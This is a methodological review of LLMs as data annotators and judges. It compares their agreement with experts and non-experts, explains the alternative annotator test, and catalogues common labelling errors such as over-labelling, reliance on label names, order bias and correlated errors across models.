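Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, compared six LLM judges with a human expert on a public set of expert reviews in science and engineering. The comparison is a supplementary analysis in a November 2026 paper that is mainly about deciding when to check a label again. Three experts had rated 92 of the records. The first two agreed on 76 of them, and Yang and colleagues used the label those two experts shared as the reference. The third expert, working independently, matched it on 75 of the 76 (98.7%). The LLM judges matched it on roughly 74% to 88%, which is 10.8 to 25.0 percentage points lower than the third expert. All six differences were statistically significant.

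However, the 76 records are the easier ones. The first two experts disagreed on the other 16, so the third could have matched at most one of them on each record. If we score the third expert against one of the first two, picked at random, we would expect at most 90% agreement over all 92 records, compared with 99% on the 76. The models would also lose points on the disputed records. If they did as well there as the third expert, the gap would shrink to between 9 and 21 points.

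Selection may have exaggerated this gap but is unlikely to have produced all of it. Two experts had independently agreed on the label for each of the 76 records, so ambiguity is a weak explanation for the models missing between an eighth and a quarter of them. The comparison doesn't name the six models, so readers can't tell which generation of models the gap applies to.

### Where models match or beat people

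Other studies find no gap, or one in the model's favour. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Törnberg in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 read single tweets by members of parliament in 11 countries and chose the author's party from two options. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best human result, a majority vote of political scientists.

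Törnberg checked answers against the politician's actual party. A model can beat experts on a factual question like this because their opinions don't define the correct answer. Unlike most annotation tasks, this one has no codebook to interpret, and it favors broad knowledge of party politics in many countries, which a large model has. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the tweets or information about the people who wrote them.

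Bermejo and colleagues tested LLMs and university students on 210 Spanish news articles about municipal finances. The five tasks ranged from listing the municipalities in an article to identifying whom it criticised. Experts set the reference labels after careful deliberation, and the students did the same tasks online, with incentives for good work. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the experts' labels more closely than the students did. The models also did better on long, difficult articles than the students did on short, simple ones. But the experts' labels served only as the reference, so the study compares LLMs with outsourced coders and does not measure the gap between LLMs and an individual expert.

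"Trained" can also mean very different things. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 24 undergraduates spent a semester learning a scheme for evaluative language and still reached low agreement. The models came closest to the labels of one senior linguist, who had annotated 440 sentences as the reference. The models look strong compared with the students, but comparing them with experts would require a second linguist's labels to show how closely experts agree.

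#### Agreement between people and models in 2026

A simpler check, used in many papers from 2026, is whether a model agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose the better of two AI-written research reports. Annotators in *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) decided whether a chatbot had given in to a user's pressure, and annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether a response broke a given rule. In *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka et al., 2026), students linked phrases in car advertisements to a catalogue of features. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts scored attempts to discover scientific laws for validity, structure and signs of memorisation.

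| Study | Items | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 | 58% | 68% |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | 30 | kappa 0.40 | kappa 0.41 to 0.47 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | kappa 0.76 | kappa 0.71 |
| Ventirozos and colleagues | 108 for people, 1,301 for the model | kappa 0.64 | kappa 0.68 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 135 | kappa 0.62 to 0.91 | kappa 0.66 to 0.88 |

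In all five studies, the model's agreement with people is close to, or above, people's agreement with each other. The last row is the most impressive because the people were experts who agreed well, and the model's range comes from comparing it with each expert individually. The fourth row needs more caution because its two figures come from different samples, and Ventirozos and colleagues developed their prompt on the same 1,301 records they used to measure the model's agreement. They claim only that the model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is as reliable as one more annotator.

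Matching the agreement rate between human annotators doesn't mean much when they often disagree. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a model judging reconstructed scientific figures agreed with a human preference more often than two annotators agreed with each other. Yet when ties counted as a third answer, the model's kappa with the annotators was only 0.25 to 0.28.

Some algebra explains why low human agreement makes parity easy to find. Suppose people are right with probability *p* on a yes/no task and the model with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. Two people agree on *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of items. A person and the model agree on *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting the first from the second gives:

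difference in agreement = (2*p* − 1) × (*q* − *p*)

When annotators are compared by their agreement with human labels, the gap between the model's accuracy, *q*, and human accuracy, *p*, is multiplied by 2*p* − 1. If people are right 95% of the time, a model that is 10 points less accurate scores 9 points lower on agreement than a person does. If people are right 70% of the time, the same 10-point gap lowers agreement by only 4 points, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

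The experts who compared research reports agreed with each other 58% of the time. If each comparison has a right answer, this implies that an expert picks it 70% of the time. The model's 68% agreement with the experts would then correspond to an accuracy of 95%. But the confidence interval for that agreement runs from 54% to 80%, and the lower end corresponds to an accuracy of only 60%. Ten pairs of reports are too few to show whether the model is more or less accurate than the experts.

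A second problem arises when a study compares the model with a group average but compares people with each other one by one. An average is more stable than a single rater, so anyone will agree with it better. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge's correlation with the mean of 16 experts was well above the experts' average correlation with each other, which was 0.158. The fair benchmark is how well a seventeenth expert would correlate with that mean. For *k* raters whose average pairwise correlation is *r*, it is approximately:

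√*k* × *r* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *k* = 16 and *r* = 0.158, this gives 0.34. The model should have to beat 0.34, not 0.158, before anyone calls it better than a typical expert.

#### What separates the two groups of results

The studies that found large shortfalls compared LLMs with labels that experts had agreed on, and their human baseline was either missing or close to 100%. Most of the results without a gap come from comparisons with students, crowd workers or raters who often disagreed among themselves. Törnberg's result fits neither group because the right answer was a matter of fact. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. A project can only learn its own gap by having an individual expert label the same items as the model.

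This doesn't explain everything. The five experts who scored scientific laws agreed well, and the model still fell within their range. In Liu and colleagues' blind comparison, an expert preferred human and model labels about equally often, which also points to a small gap on at least one detailed codebook. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two models small enough to run locally and found that nine people's ratings correlated at 0.967 on average. With people that consistent, noise in their ratings can't account for any substantial disagreement between them and the models.

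The age of the models also complicates the comparison. Tseng and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and early 2025, whereas most of the agreement studies used 2026 models, so better models may account for part of the difference. These studies use the newest models mainly in other roles. Ventirozos and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to check 1,445 links that Gemini had made, and the two rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them. The check had no expert score for comparison and didn't look for links that Gemini had missed. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with three human annotators on 391 labels and found an average kappa of 0.68, but it doesn't describe the annotators as experts. The gap between experts and the strongest models of late 2026 is therefore still unknown, and the averages of 64% to 69% from older models shouldn't be taken as an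 estimate of it.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues proposed a test that scores both the model and each human annotator against the other human annotators. This provides the missing baseline without requiring a separate reference label.

The test leaves out each human annotator in turn and scores both that person and the model by the share of the remaining annotators they agree with. Suppose annotators A and B label an item "yes", C labels it "no", and the model labels it "yes". When C is left out, C scores 0 and the model scores 1, since A and B both labeled the item "yes".

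| Left out | Remaining labels | Model's score | Left-out person's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2 | tie |
| B | yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2 | tie |
| C | yes, yes | 1 | 0 | model closer |

The next step is to repeat this for every item and count how often each side did at least as well as the other. Suppose that over 100 items the model is closer to the rest of the group on 8, A is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's advantage probability against A is 0.88, and A's against the model is 0.92.

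On these numbers A is slightly better. But A also costs more, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from A's figure. The model beats A if its 0.88 is significantly higher than 0.92 − ε. With ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.82, and a *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, so the model fails. With ε = 0.2 the threshold is 0.72, and the model passes easily. Because the same labels can lead to either verdict, it is important to set ε before looking at the results.

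The test repeats this comparison for every annotator, corrects for the number of comparisons, and computes the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beat. A model passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so with three annotators it has to beat two. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold where mistakes have serious consequences.

They applied the test to ten datasets and six models, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best. Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of both in their expert study, where the models averaged 65% to 68%, so a model can look able or unable to replace human annotators depending on the task and the measure. The count of nine is also generous, because trying several models and prompts gave each dataset several chances to produce a pass.

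#### A version for changing groups of annotators

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which large projects often can't arrange. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, including the designers of the original test, published a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the model's. If Krippendorff's alpha stays about as high as before, the model's labels reflect the judgments the annotators share.

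By default, disagreement can grow by at most a tenth when a model replaces one person on the panel. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The model passes if the panel stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples. The limit is tighter for larger panels, where one label matters less. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports such a replacement using a different agreement measure, Fleiss' kappa, which fell from 0.658 to 0.640. That loss of 0.018 is about half of what the one-tenth rule would allow a small panel.

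Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard step-by-step prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best of five prompting techniques for each combination raised this to 47%. About 100 items were often enough to determine whether a model passed. The result depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on one task is not a good reason to skip the test on another.

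#### What a pass leaves open

Both tests measure how closely a model matches the annotators, so a model can pass with incorrect labels if it makes the same mistakes they do.

Passing the alternative annotator test against crowd workers doesn't show that an LLM matches experts, and even a test against experts can be easy to pass if the experts disagree with each other. Nagl and colleagues ran the test on six LLM judges of German law answers, and two passed when grading solutions written by people. But the test compares a judge with one ordinary reviewer, and legal graders can differ by six points out of 18 on the same answer, so a single grade from either may be unreliable.

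An average over items can also hide a specific failure. If a label applies to 2% of items, a model that never uses it loses at most 2% of comparisons and can still pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for such unbalanced labels. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can also pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and they recommend a separate test for each group whose view matters.

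Finally, a model can only preserve agreement among human annotators if they agree to begin with. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with an expert slightly more than another person did, but kappa between the human readers was 0.17. The paper treats this as a fault in the labels and describes a plan to replace them with fewer categories and checkable criteria before scoring more judges.

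## Mistakes that LLM annotators repeat

Two equally accurate models can need different remedies. Suppose a codebook on protests excludes labour strikes, and 60 of 1,000 news reports describe strikes. Model A labels every strike as a protest and makes no other mistakes. Model B also mislabels 60 reports, but a new random 60 on each run. Both are 94% accurate. If a researcher runs each model five times and keeps the majority label, all 60 of Model A's errors will remain, but only about two of Model B's will.

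Model A's error is systematic, meaning that it errs in the same direction on similar items, so repetition doesn't remove the error. (Xu and colleagues use "systematic" differently, for errors that come from the task itself.) Repetition can even make Model A's error look smaller than Model B's, though it is the harder problem, because two runs of Model A agree on every report, while two runs of Model B agree on only about 89%.

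Rerunning a model measures its consistency, not its correctness. Liu and colleagues ran four of their five models twice, and each assigned the same set of codes both times to 71% to 99% of messages. The five models matched a human coder's set exactly on only 14% to 18% of messages. Random variation between runs can't explain a difference that large, although the blind review suggested that many of the mismatches were not model errors.

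Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had GPT-4 label each text at least five times. GPT-4 gave the same label every time for about 85% of texts, and those labels were clearly more accurate than the rest. But if the model's average accuracy of 86% held for these runs, roughly one in nine of the unanimous labels was wrong. To find such errors, a researcher has to compare the labels with an outside standard or change something between runs that shouldn't affect the label.

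### Applying a label too freely

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compares LLM and expert labels on interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts described their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 interviews, answer by answer. GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2 then applied 19 of the same codes, and all three used most of them too often. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5-turbo's.

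One possible reason is that the codebook distinguishes ambition from aspiration differently from ordinary usage. It defines an ambition as a concrete goal, such as becoming a doctor, and an aspiration as a value, such as living with dignity. In everyday English, a mother who hopes her daughter will become a doctor has an aspiration. An annotator who follows that usage would apply "secular aspiration" to many answers that belong under ambition. Ashwin and colleagues similarly propose that models carry over preconceptions from their training data, but they didn't test this.

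The 2025 journal version of Ashwin and colleagues' paper adds Llama 3 and keeps the main conclusion. According to Liu and colleagues, over-prediction in that version exceeded five to one on some categories. Rare labels can produce such ratios even when a model has no bias toward applying a label. For example, a model that mislabels 5% of the items that deserve a label and 5% of those that don't will over-predict the label if few items deserve it.

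| True share of items with the label | Share the model reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |

When a label is rare, an annotator has far more chances to produce false positives than false negatives, as in the earlier example of threats. Many of the interview codes were very rare, which probably explains some of the over-prediction.

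The same caution applies to the best-known evidence that LLMs over-apply labels. Pangakis and Wolken used GPT-4 to replicate 27 yes/no annotation tasks from 11 datasets, chosen because they were not openly available online and so were unlikely to be in its training data. Median recall was 0.83 and median precision 0.65. Recall exceeded precision on 20 tasks, which means GPT-4 applied the label to too many texts in those tasks. But in the median task only 24.5% of texts had the label. At that rate, a model that misclassified 17% of the texts with the label and 17% of those without it would have a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.61, close to GPT-4's medians. Medians from different tasks don't combine exactly, but high recall with low precision is weak evidence of a bias towards yes.

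Reading the false positives gives better evidence. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one author checked 60 passages per code that a model had marked as positive. One recurring error was "meta-discussion", where a passage discusses a criterion without using it. A model making this error would apply the code "judges the work by its originality" to a passage arguing that people overvalue originality. The author read the model's reasons while checking the passages, which may have influenced the verdicts.

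Asking a model about one label at a time can also produce false positives. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of a drone strike in Pakistan. A model given only the definition of assassination may well apply that label, because the prompt leaves out the codebook's separate category for assassinations by drone. This explanation is plausible, but their preliminary experiments found no difference in accuracy that would settle how much it matters.

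Newer models seem to over-apply labels less. Using Liu and colleagues' 72 codes, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders. The verifier judged some of the extra codes to be improvements.

The simplest check is to compare how often the model and the experts use each label on the same few hundred items. If the model uses a label more often, the next step is to calculate its error rate separately for items that the experts did and did not give that label. Similar rates suggest that the model overuses the label because the label is rare, while a much higher rate on the items without it suggests that the model reads the definition too broadly.

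### Applying a label too rarely

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on the same educator messages, assigning too few codes. It left 40.7% of the messages without any code, compared with 2.2% for the human coders. It found only 27% of the codes that people had assigned, and about half of the codes it did assign matched theirs. For example, a teacher's request for a graded quiz on a state standard could need one code for the assessment and another for the standard, and GPT-4o might assign only one or neither.

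Liu and colleagues describe this as a different coding strategy but don't explain where it comes from. The format of the task may contribute. Ashwin and colleagues asked about each code separately, so their models had to answer yes or no 19 times. A model that returns a list from 72 codes can omit a code without evaluating it. But the other four models had the same prompt and list, and the three strongest used more codes than people did, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The failure seems specific to GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

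*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* describes a similar case from earlier work, in which ChatGPT marked evaluative words in talks. The words it marked were mostly right, but it missed many others. That task also required the model to find the items to label, which makes items easy to miss.

Counting the items a model left unlabeled takes minutes and requires no expert labels. If two models given the same prompt have very different counts, at least one is using the codebook in an unusual way. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this, since a model that never assigned any of the 72 codes would still be right on about 97% of the yes/no decisions.

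### Missing what the text implies

If a teacher asks a chatbot for the same article at three reading levels, an experienced educator would recognise this as scaffolding, even though the request never mentions it. In Liu and colleagues' study, the overlap between people and models was highest for codes that are evident from the wording, such as grading (0.63) and generating feedback to students (0.57). It was below 0.2 for about 35 codes, most of which require the annotator to infer a purpose, and was 0.03 for professional development needs.

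Missing the intent of a request can also lead a model to apply a wrong label. A teacher who wants a short quiz to see what the class has understood so far is asking for a formative assessment, one that guides further teaching. A model that responds to the word "quiz" might code it as a summative assessment, which measures what students have learned by the end. When people and models disagreed about the summative code, the verifier supported 75% of the human uses and 21% of the models' uses. For the code covering multimedia in teaching, the figures were 71% and 35%.

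The proposed cause is that models rely on surface wording and don't reliably infer an unstated purpose. Other studies fit this explanation. Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 did poorly on tasks that required inferences about a conversation's context, or cultural knowledge to tell national, racial and religious identities apart. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated essay scoring, cites a similar result from Emirtekin and Özarslan. When four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, graded university students' short answers, they agreed with human graders more on factual criteria than on criteria that required inference.

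This evidence is all correlational, and people find implied meaning difficult too. In a study of film reviews cited in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, human annotators agreed least on implicit evaluations. The verifier also preferred the models on inquiry questions, another code that depends on purpose. Labels that require inference are therefore worth checking, but the model won't necessarily get them wrong. The problem persists in 2026 models, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among those tested.

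A project can test whether a model relies on a technique's name by writing about 20 pairs of items. One item in each pair names the technique ("give me tiered scaffolding for this text") and the other describes it without the name. If the model labels the named items correctly but misses the others, it is relying on the name.

### Using the everyday meaning of a label

A model can also give the right label without using the codebook, because the label's name is informative. This only becomes apparent when the codebook departs from ordinary usage. The Crowd Counting Consortium's protest data include rallies in support of a person or policy, but CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category. A model that relies on a general idea of protest will mislabel these rallies under one of the two schemes.

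Halterman and Keith found errors of this kind when they read Mistral-7B's outputs. One news report used the word "rally" in its first sentence, and the model labelled it a rally, although it fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. For a party manifesto sentence in favour of education spending, the model answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", even though the codebook's welfare entry explicitly excludes education.

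They also designed tests that change the codebook and check whether the model still follows it. One replaces each category's name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1. Another swaps the names, so that each definition appears under a different category's name. A third adds an arbitrary rule that a category doesn't apply if the document mentions an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should change its answer only when both the rule and the elephant are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on the elephant test and were less accurate when the names were replaced or swapped.

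In November 2026, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues repeated the swap on a larger scale in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. The table shows Mistral-7B's answers.

| Dataset | Follows the new definition | Keeps the original meaning of the name | Another valid label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the US | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
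| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

On the violence data, most answers fit neither scheme, so the swap seems to have confused the model more than it revealed a reliance on names. Part of the confusion may come from the codebook. Its entry for riots classifies a clash between students and police as a violent political demonstration, and such a cross-reference becomes misleading once the names are swapped. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own swap test, where some instructions and definitions still used the old names.

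Training models on human labels did not solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and repeated the test. The share of answers that kept the original meaning rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share that followed the new definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. Training had made the models better at applying the labels' original meanings, which is useful when the codebook stays the same.

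Adding similar labelled examples to the prompt can mislead in the same way. These examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence data from 0.55 to 0.77. But on the two datasets with large gains, copying the most common label among the retrieved examples, without an LLM, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

Larger and newer models probably do better, though nobody has established how much. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Llama-3.3-70B still had a higher F1 when the "Other" category kept its name than when it had an anonymous label. The strongest evidence of progress comes from Mamaev and colleagues, who compared published protest definitions and found that Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly changed their labels in the direction the rules required. That test was easier than a random swap, because each definition was a sensible account of protest and so still fitted the name. A researcher's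 own codebook is usually closer to this easier case.

The quickest check is to run the model once with only the label names and once with the full codebook. For Llama-3.3-70B, adding the codebook raised F1 on the violence data from 0.59 to 0.70 but left it almost unchanged on US protests (0.66 and 0.65). If the definitions make no difference, either the names already convey them or the model isn't using them. Replacing the names with placeholders can help distinguish these two explanations, provided the researcher also updates every cross-reference.

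### Confusing neighbouring categories

LLM annotators sometimes mistake one category for another much more often than the reverse. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Ming Liu, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify why Llama-3.1-8B had answered medical exam questions wrongly. Haiku attributed most of the wrong answers either to wrong medical facts or to broken logic connecting correct facts. Two fourth-year clinical students, who didn't see Haiku's labels, classified a sample of 500 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked 500.

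| Who checked Haiku's labels | Agreed with "wrong facts" | Agreed with "broken logic" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical students | 82% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 44% |

Opus accepted most of Haiku's labels in the first class and rejected over half in the second. In a separate comparison of 100 answers, Claude Sonnet and Opus each changed about 56% of Haiku's "broken logic" labels to "wrong facts".

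The students' labels suggest that the two stronger models were not correcting the weaker one. If both checks used the same 500 answers, the students agreed with Haiku rather than Opus on at least 27% of the answers that Haiku had labeled as broken logic (71% + 56% − 100%). The students were not perfectly consistent (kappa 0.61), and the sample deliberately included many borderline cases. They had clinical training but were not experts in classifying reasoning errors, so the study can't establish which model was right.

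A plausible explanation is that the classes overlap. Suppose an answer correctly states that ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus and that the patient is pregnant, then recommends an ACE inhibitor. The error is in the logic, but the recommendation is also a false medical statement, so an annotator who searches for false statements will find one. Almost any broken argument ends in a false statement, which would push labels towards "wrong facts" unless the codebook specifies which class takes priority. The prompt asked for the primary failure but defined each class in only one sentence.

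Political event coding has similar boundaries. In He, Brandt and colleagues' codebook, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is threatening them, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. The subject and most of the words stay the same. The best prompt for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters reached a macro F1 of 0.63 on the 15 categories. An older system, which uses a hand-built decision tree to determine whether an action was announced, done or stopped, reached 0.82. This supports the view that the models have difficulty applying the boundary rules, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

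Human annotators also have trouble with the boundaries between categories. In evaluative language, they often confuse judgements of people's behaviour with appreciation of things, since the same word can express both. Errors may also come from the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* traced errors in the "Other" category to two defective codebook entries.

A researcher can find a one-way confusion by cross-tabulating the labels of two models, or of a model and an expert. If the first annotator chooses X and the second chooses Y for 40 items, and the reverse happens for 38, the boundary between the classes is probably just unclear. If the counts are 40 and 3, the two annotators are using different boundaries. The researcher can then change a single phrase in an item, such as "announced" to "staged", to see whether the model applies the rule.

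### Losing accuracy as categories multiply

Xu and colleagues list among the recurring errors of LLM annotators that they struggle as the number of categories grows. He, Brandt and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the same predictions at three levels of detail. With the full codebook, average macro F1 fell from 0.91 for two categories (cooperation or conflict) to 0.81 for four and 0.63 for 15.

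Some of this decline comes from the scoring, because the two- and four-category labels were made by grouping the 15 detailed ones. If a model confuses a threat with a protest, the error isn't counted at the top level because both are conflict. The result shows that fine distinctions are harder, but not that a long list of options confuses the model.

Comparisons across datasets can also be misleading. Halterman and Keith tested two models with three codebooks. The last column below gives the weighted F1 of an annotator that always chooses the most common category.

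| Codebook | Categories | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Most common category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the US | 8 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Scores fall as the number of categories rises. But the models beat a baseline that always gives the same answer by much more on 12 categories than on eight, so one very common category accounts for much of the protest score. The manifesto result is poor by any standard, and in a sample of 62 outputs, 45% didn't follow the labeling instructions. Mistral-7B gave several labels at once or made up new ones. The long list of categories did cause errors on this task, though software that accepts only valid labels could prevent some of them.

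The strongest 2026 models cope much better, judging by the blind review of Liu and colleagues' 72 codes.

A researcher can test whether the length of the label list matters by having the model label a sample with the full codebook, merging those labels into broad groups, and comparing them with the model's answers when asked for the broad groups directly. If the direct answers are clearly better, the list is too long and a two-step procedure may help. If they are about the same, the errors come from the distinctions between labels.

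### Reacting to order and length

When He, Brandt and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in a codebook, 21.2% of the predictions for 312 items changed, even though the labels meant the same thing. A completed hunger strike, for example, should be labeled a protest wherever that entry appears. Random sampling did not cause the changes, because the models always chose their most probable output. Each item has only one correct label, so when the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Even without reference labels, this shows that the average error rate across the two orders was at least 10.6%.

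Halterman and Keith found that all four models they tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, were sensitive to order. They suspect that models attend unevenly to different parts of a long prompt. Xu and colleagues report that models may favour earlier options, which other researchers link to how these models generate text one piece at a time. The sensitivity is well documented in small models, but these experiments don't isolate either cause.

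Answer length matters mainly when a model judges other models' answers. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs tend to prefer the longer of two equally correct answers, even when the extra length is a paragraph repeating the main point. The proposed cause is training on human feedback, in which people may have rewarded longer responses. This bias is hard to separate from a reasonable preference for informative answers, because longer answers often contain more information.

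Both effects are easy to test in any model, and order is worth testing because the published figures come from small models and may not describe current ones. The test for order is to reverse the options and count how many labels change. When a model compares two answers, each pair should be shown in both orders, and the result should count as a tie if the winner depends on position. The test for length is to add a paragraph that repeats what an answer already says and count how often that answer starts to win. Human reviewers should be tested too. Liu and colleagues' verifier preferred the second of the two sets 52.2% of the time, which is compatible with no position effect.

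### Working in other languages

The evidence that LLMs annotate non-English text less accurately is weaker than often assumed. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Mohta and colleagues to warn of this problem, which is plausible because models see less training data in many languages. Yi's own experiment used a page from an 1887 French medical directory, where an entry might give a doctor's name, diploma year, address and consulting hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 had word error rates between 4% and 14%. Without a similar page in English, we can't tell how much of the error was due to the French and how much to the old print and crowded layout.

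In November 2026, however, Baumartz and colleagues reported contrary evidence for German. They had 15 open-weight models score 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. They tried 523 configurations, so the best one's result is partly luck, but it would still be hard to explain if the models had a severe handicap in German. German has far more text online than most languages, so the finding may not extend to Bengali, let alone Rohingya.

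A bilingual expert can test for the problem with about 100 items. The model labels each item in the original language and in a careful translation, and the expert examines only the items where the two labels differ. If the label from the translation is usually right, the language is probably causing the errors. If each label is right about half the time, the items themselves may be difficult.

### Making different errors for different groups and topics

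An overall error rate of 10% does more damage if it is 5% for one group and 15% for another than if it is the same for both. In the refugee interviews, Ashwin and colleagues checked whether the errors on each code were related to the speaker's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. For the LLMs, they found strong evidence of a relationship on many of the 19 codes. For small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels, they found a relationship on only one code, about what chance would produce at the 5% significance level.

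One code marked parents with low educational ambitions for their child. In the sociologists' labels, low ambitions were more common among refugees than among their hosts and had no clear connection with the child's sex. A researcher who had only ChatGPT's labels would have wrongly reported that refugees and hosts did not differ and that low ambitions were significantly more common when the eldest child was a boy.

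Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contain too little about communities like these. The study doesn't test this, and translation could also explain the errors. The models read machine translations into English, and interviews held in Rohingya had first been transcribed into Bengali, an extra step that could have made those answers harder to label correctly. The models did handle some unfamiliar vocabulary. When one parent hoped that a son would finish "Noorani", go on to "Hafezi" and teach in a madrasa, all three models correctly recorded a religious aspiration. The prompt had mentioned madrasas and the title Hafiz, which suggests that explaining local terms can help.

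Performance also varies by topic, even within one collection of texts. In Pangakis and Wolken's study, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.26 on one labelling task and 0.81 on another that used the same political speeches. Revising the prompts brought only modest gains across their tasks. Repeating 14 of the tasks seven months later, in November 2023, raised average F1 by just 0.02, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now. The evidence on speakers' characteristics is also limited to ChatGPT and Llama models up to Llama 3.

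Researchers can test whether a model's errors differ between groups by splitting a random sample of expert-labeled items by group and comparing how often the model and the experts apply a label in each. If experts find low ambitions in 10% of answers from both refugees and hosts, but the model labels 11% of refugees' answers and 16% of hosts' answers that way, the model has created a five-point difference between the groups. Comparing only the model's label frequencies across groups wouldn't reveal this error, because a five-point difference could be real.

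## Why several models can agree on a wrong label

Models that learned from much the same text and receive the same prompt may misread the same items in the same way. A shared error occurs when several annotators give the same wrong label for the same reason. Taking the majority label from three models can correct one model's misreading of the codebook if the models make different mistakes, but it can't reveal a shared error.

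### What three matching labels are worth

Suppose three judges label items yes or no, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). They therefore agree on 52% of items, and their shared label is right on 98.5% of those (51.2/52).

If the judges are always wrong on the same items, adding a second and third leaves the chance that they are right at 80%. The middle row of the table is for judges who give identical labels on half of the items and label the rest independently.

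| Relation between errors | All three right | All three wrong | Unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 0.8% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| One judge half the time | 65.6% | 10.4% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
| Always together | 80.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

As the judges' errors overlap more, the judges agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a label is correct. In the middle row, someone who assumed the errors were independent would expect 1.5% of the unanimous labels to be wrong, but nearly 14% are.

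The labels alone don't reveal the problem, because three independent judges who were each right 91% of the time would also agree on about 76% of items. A researcher needs some reference labels to tell those judges from the ones in the middle row.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

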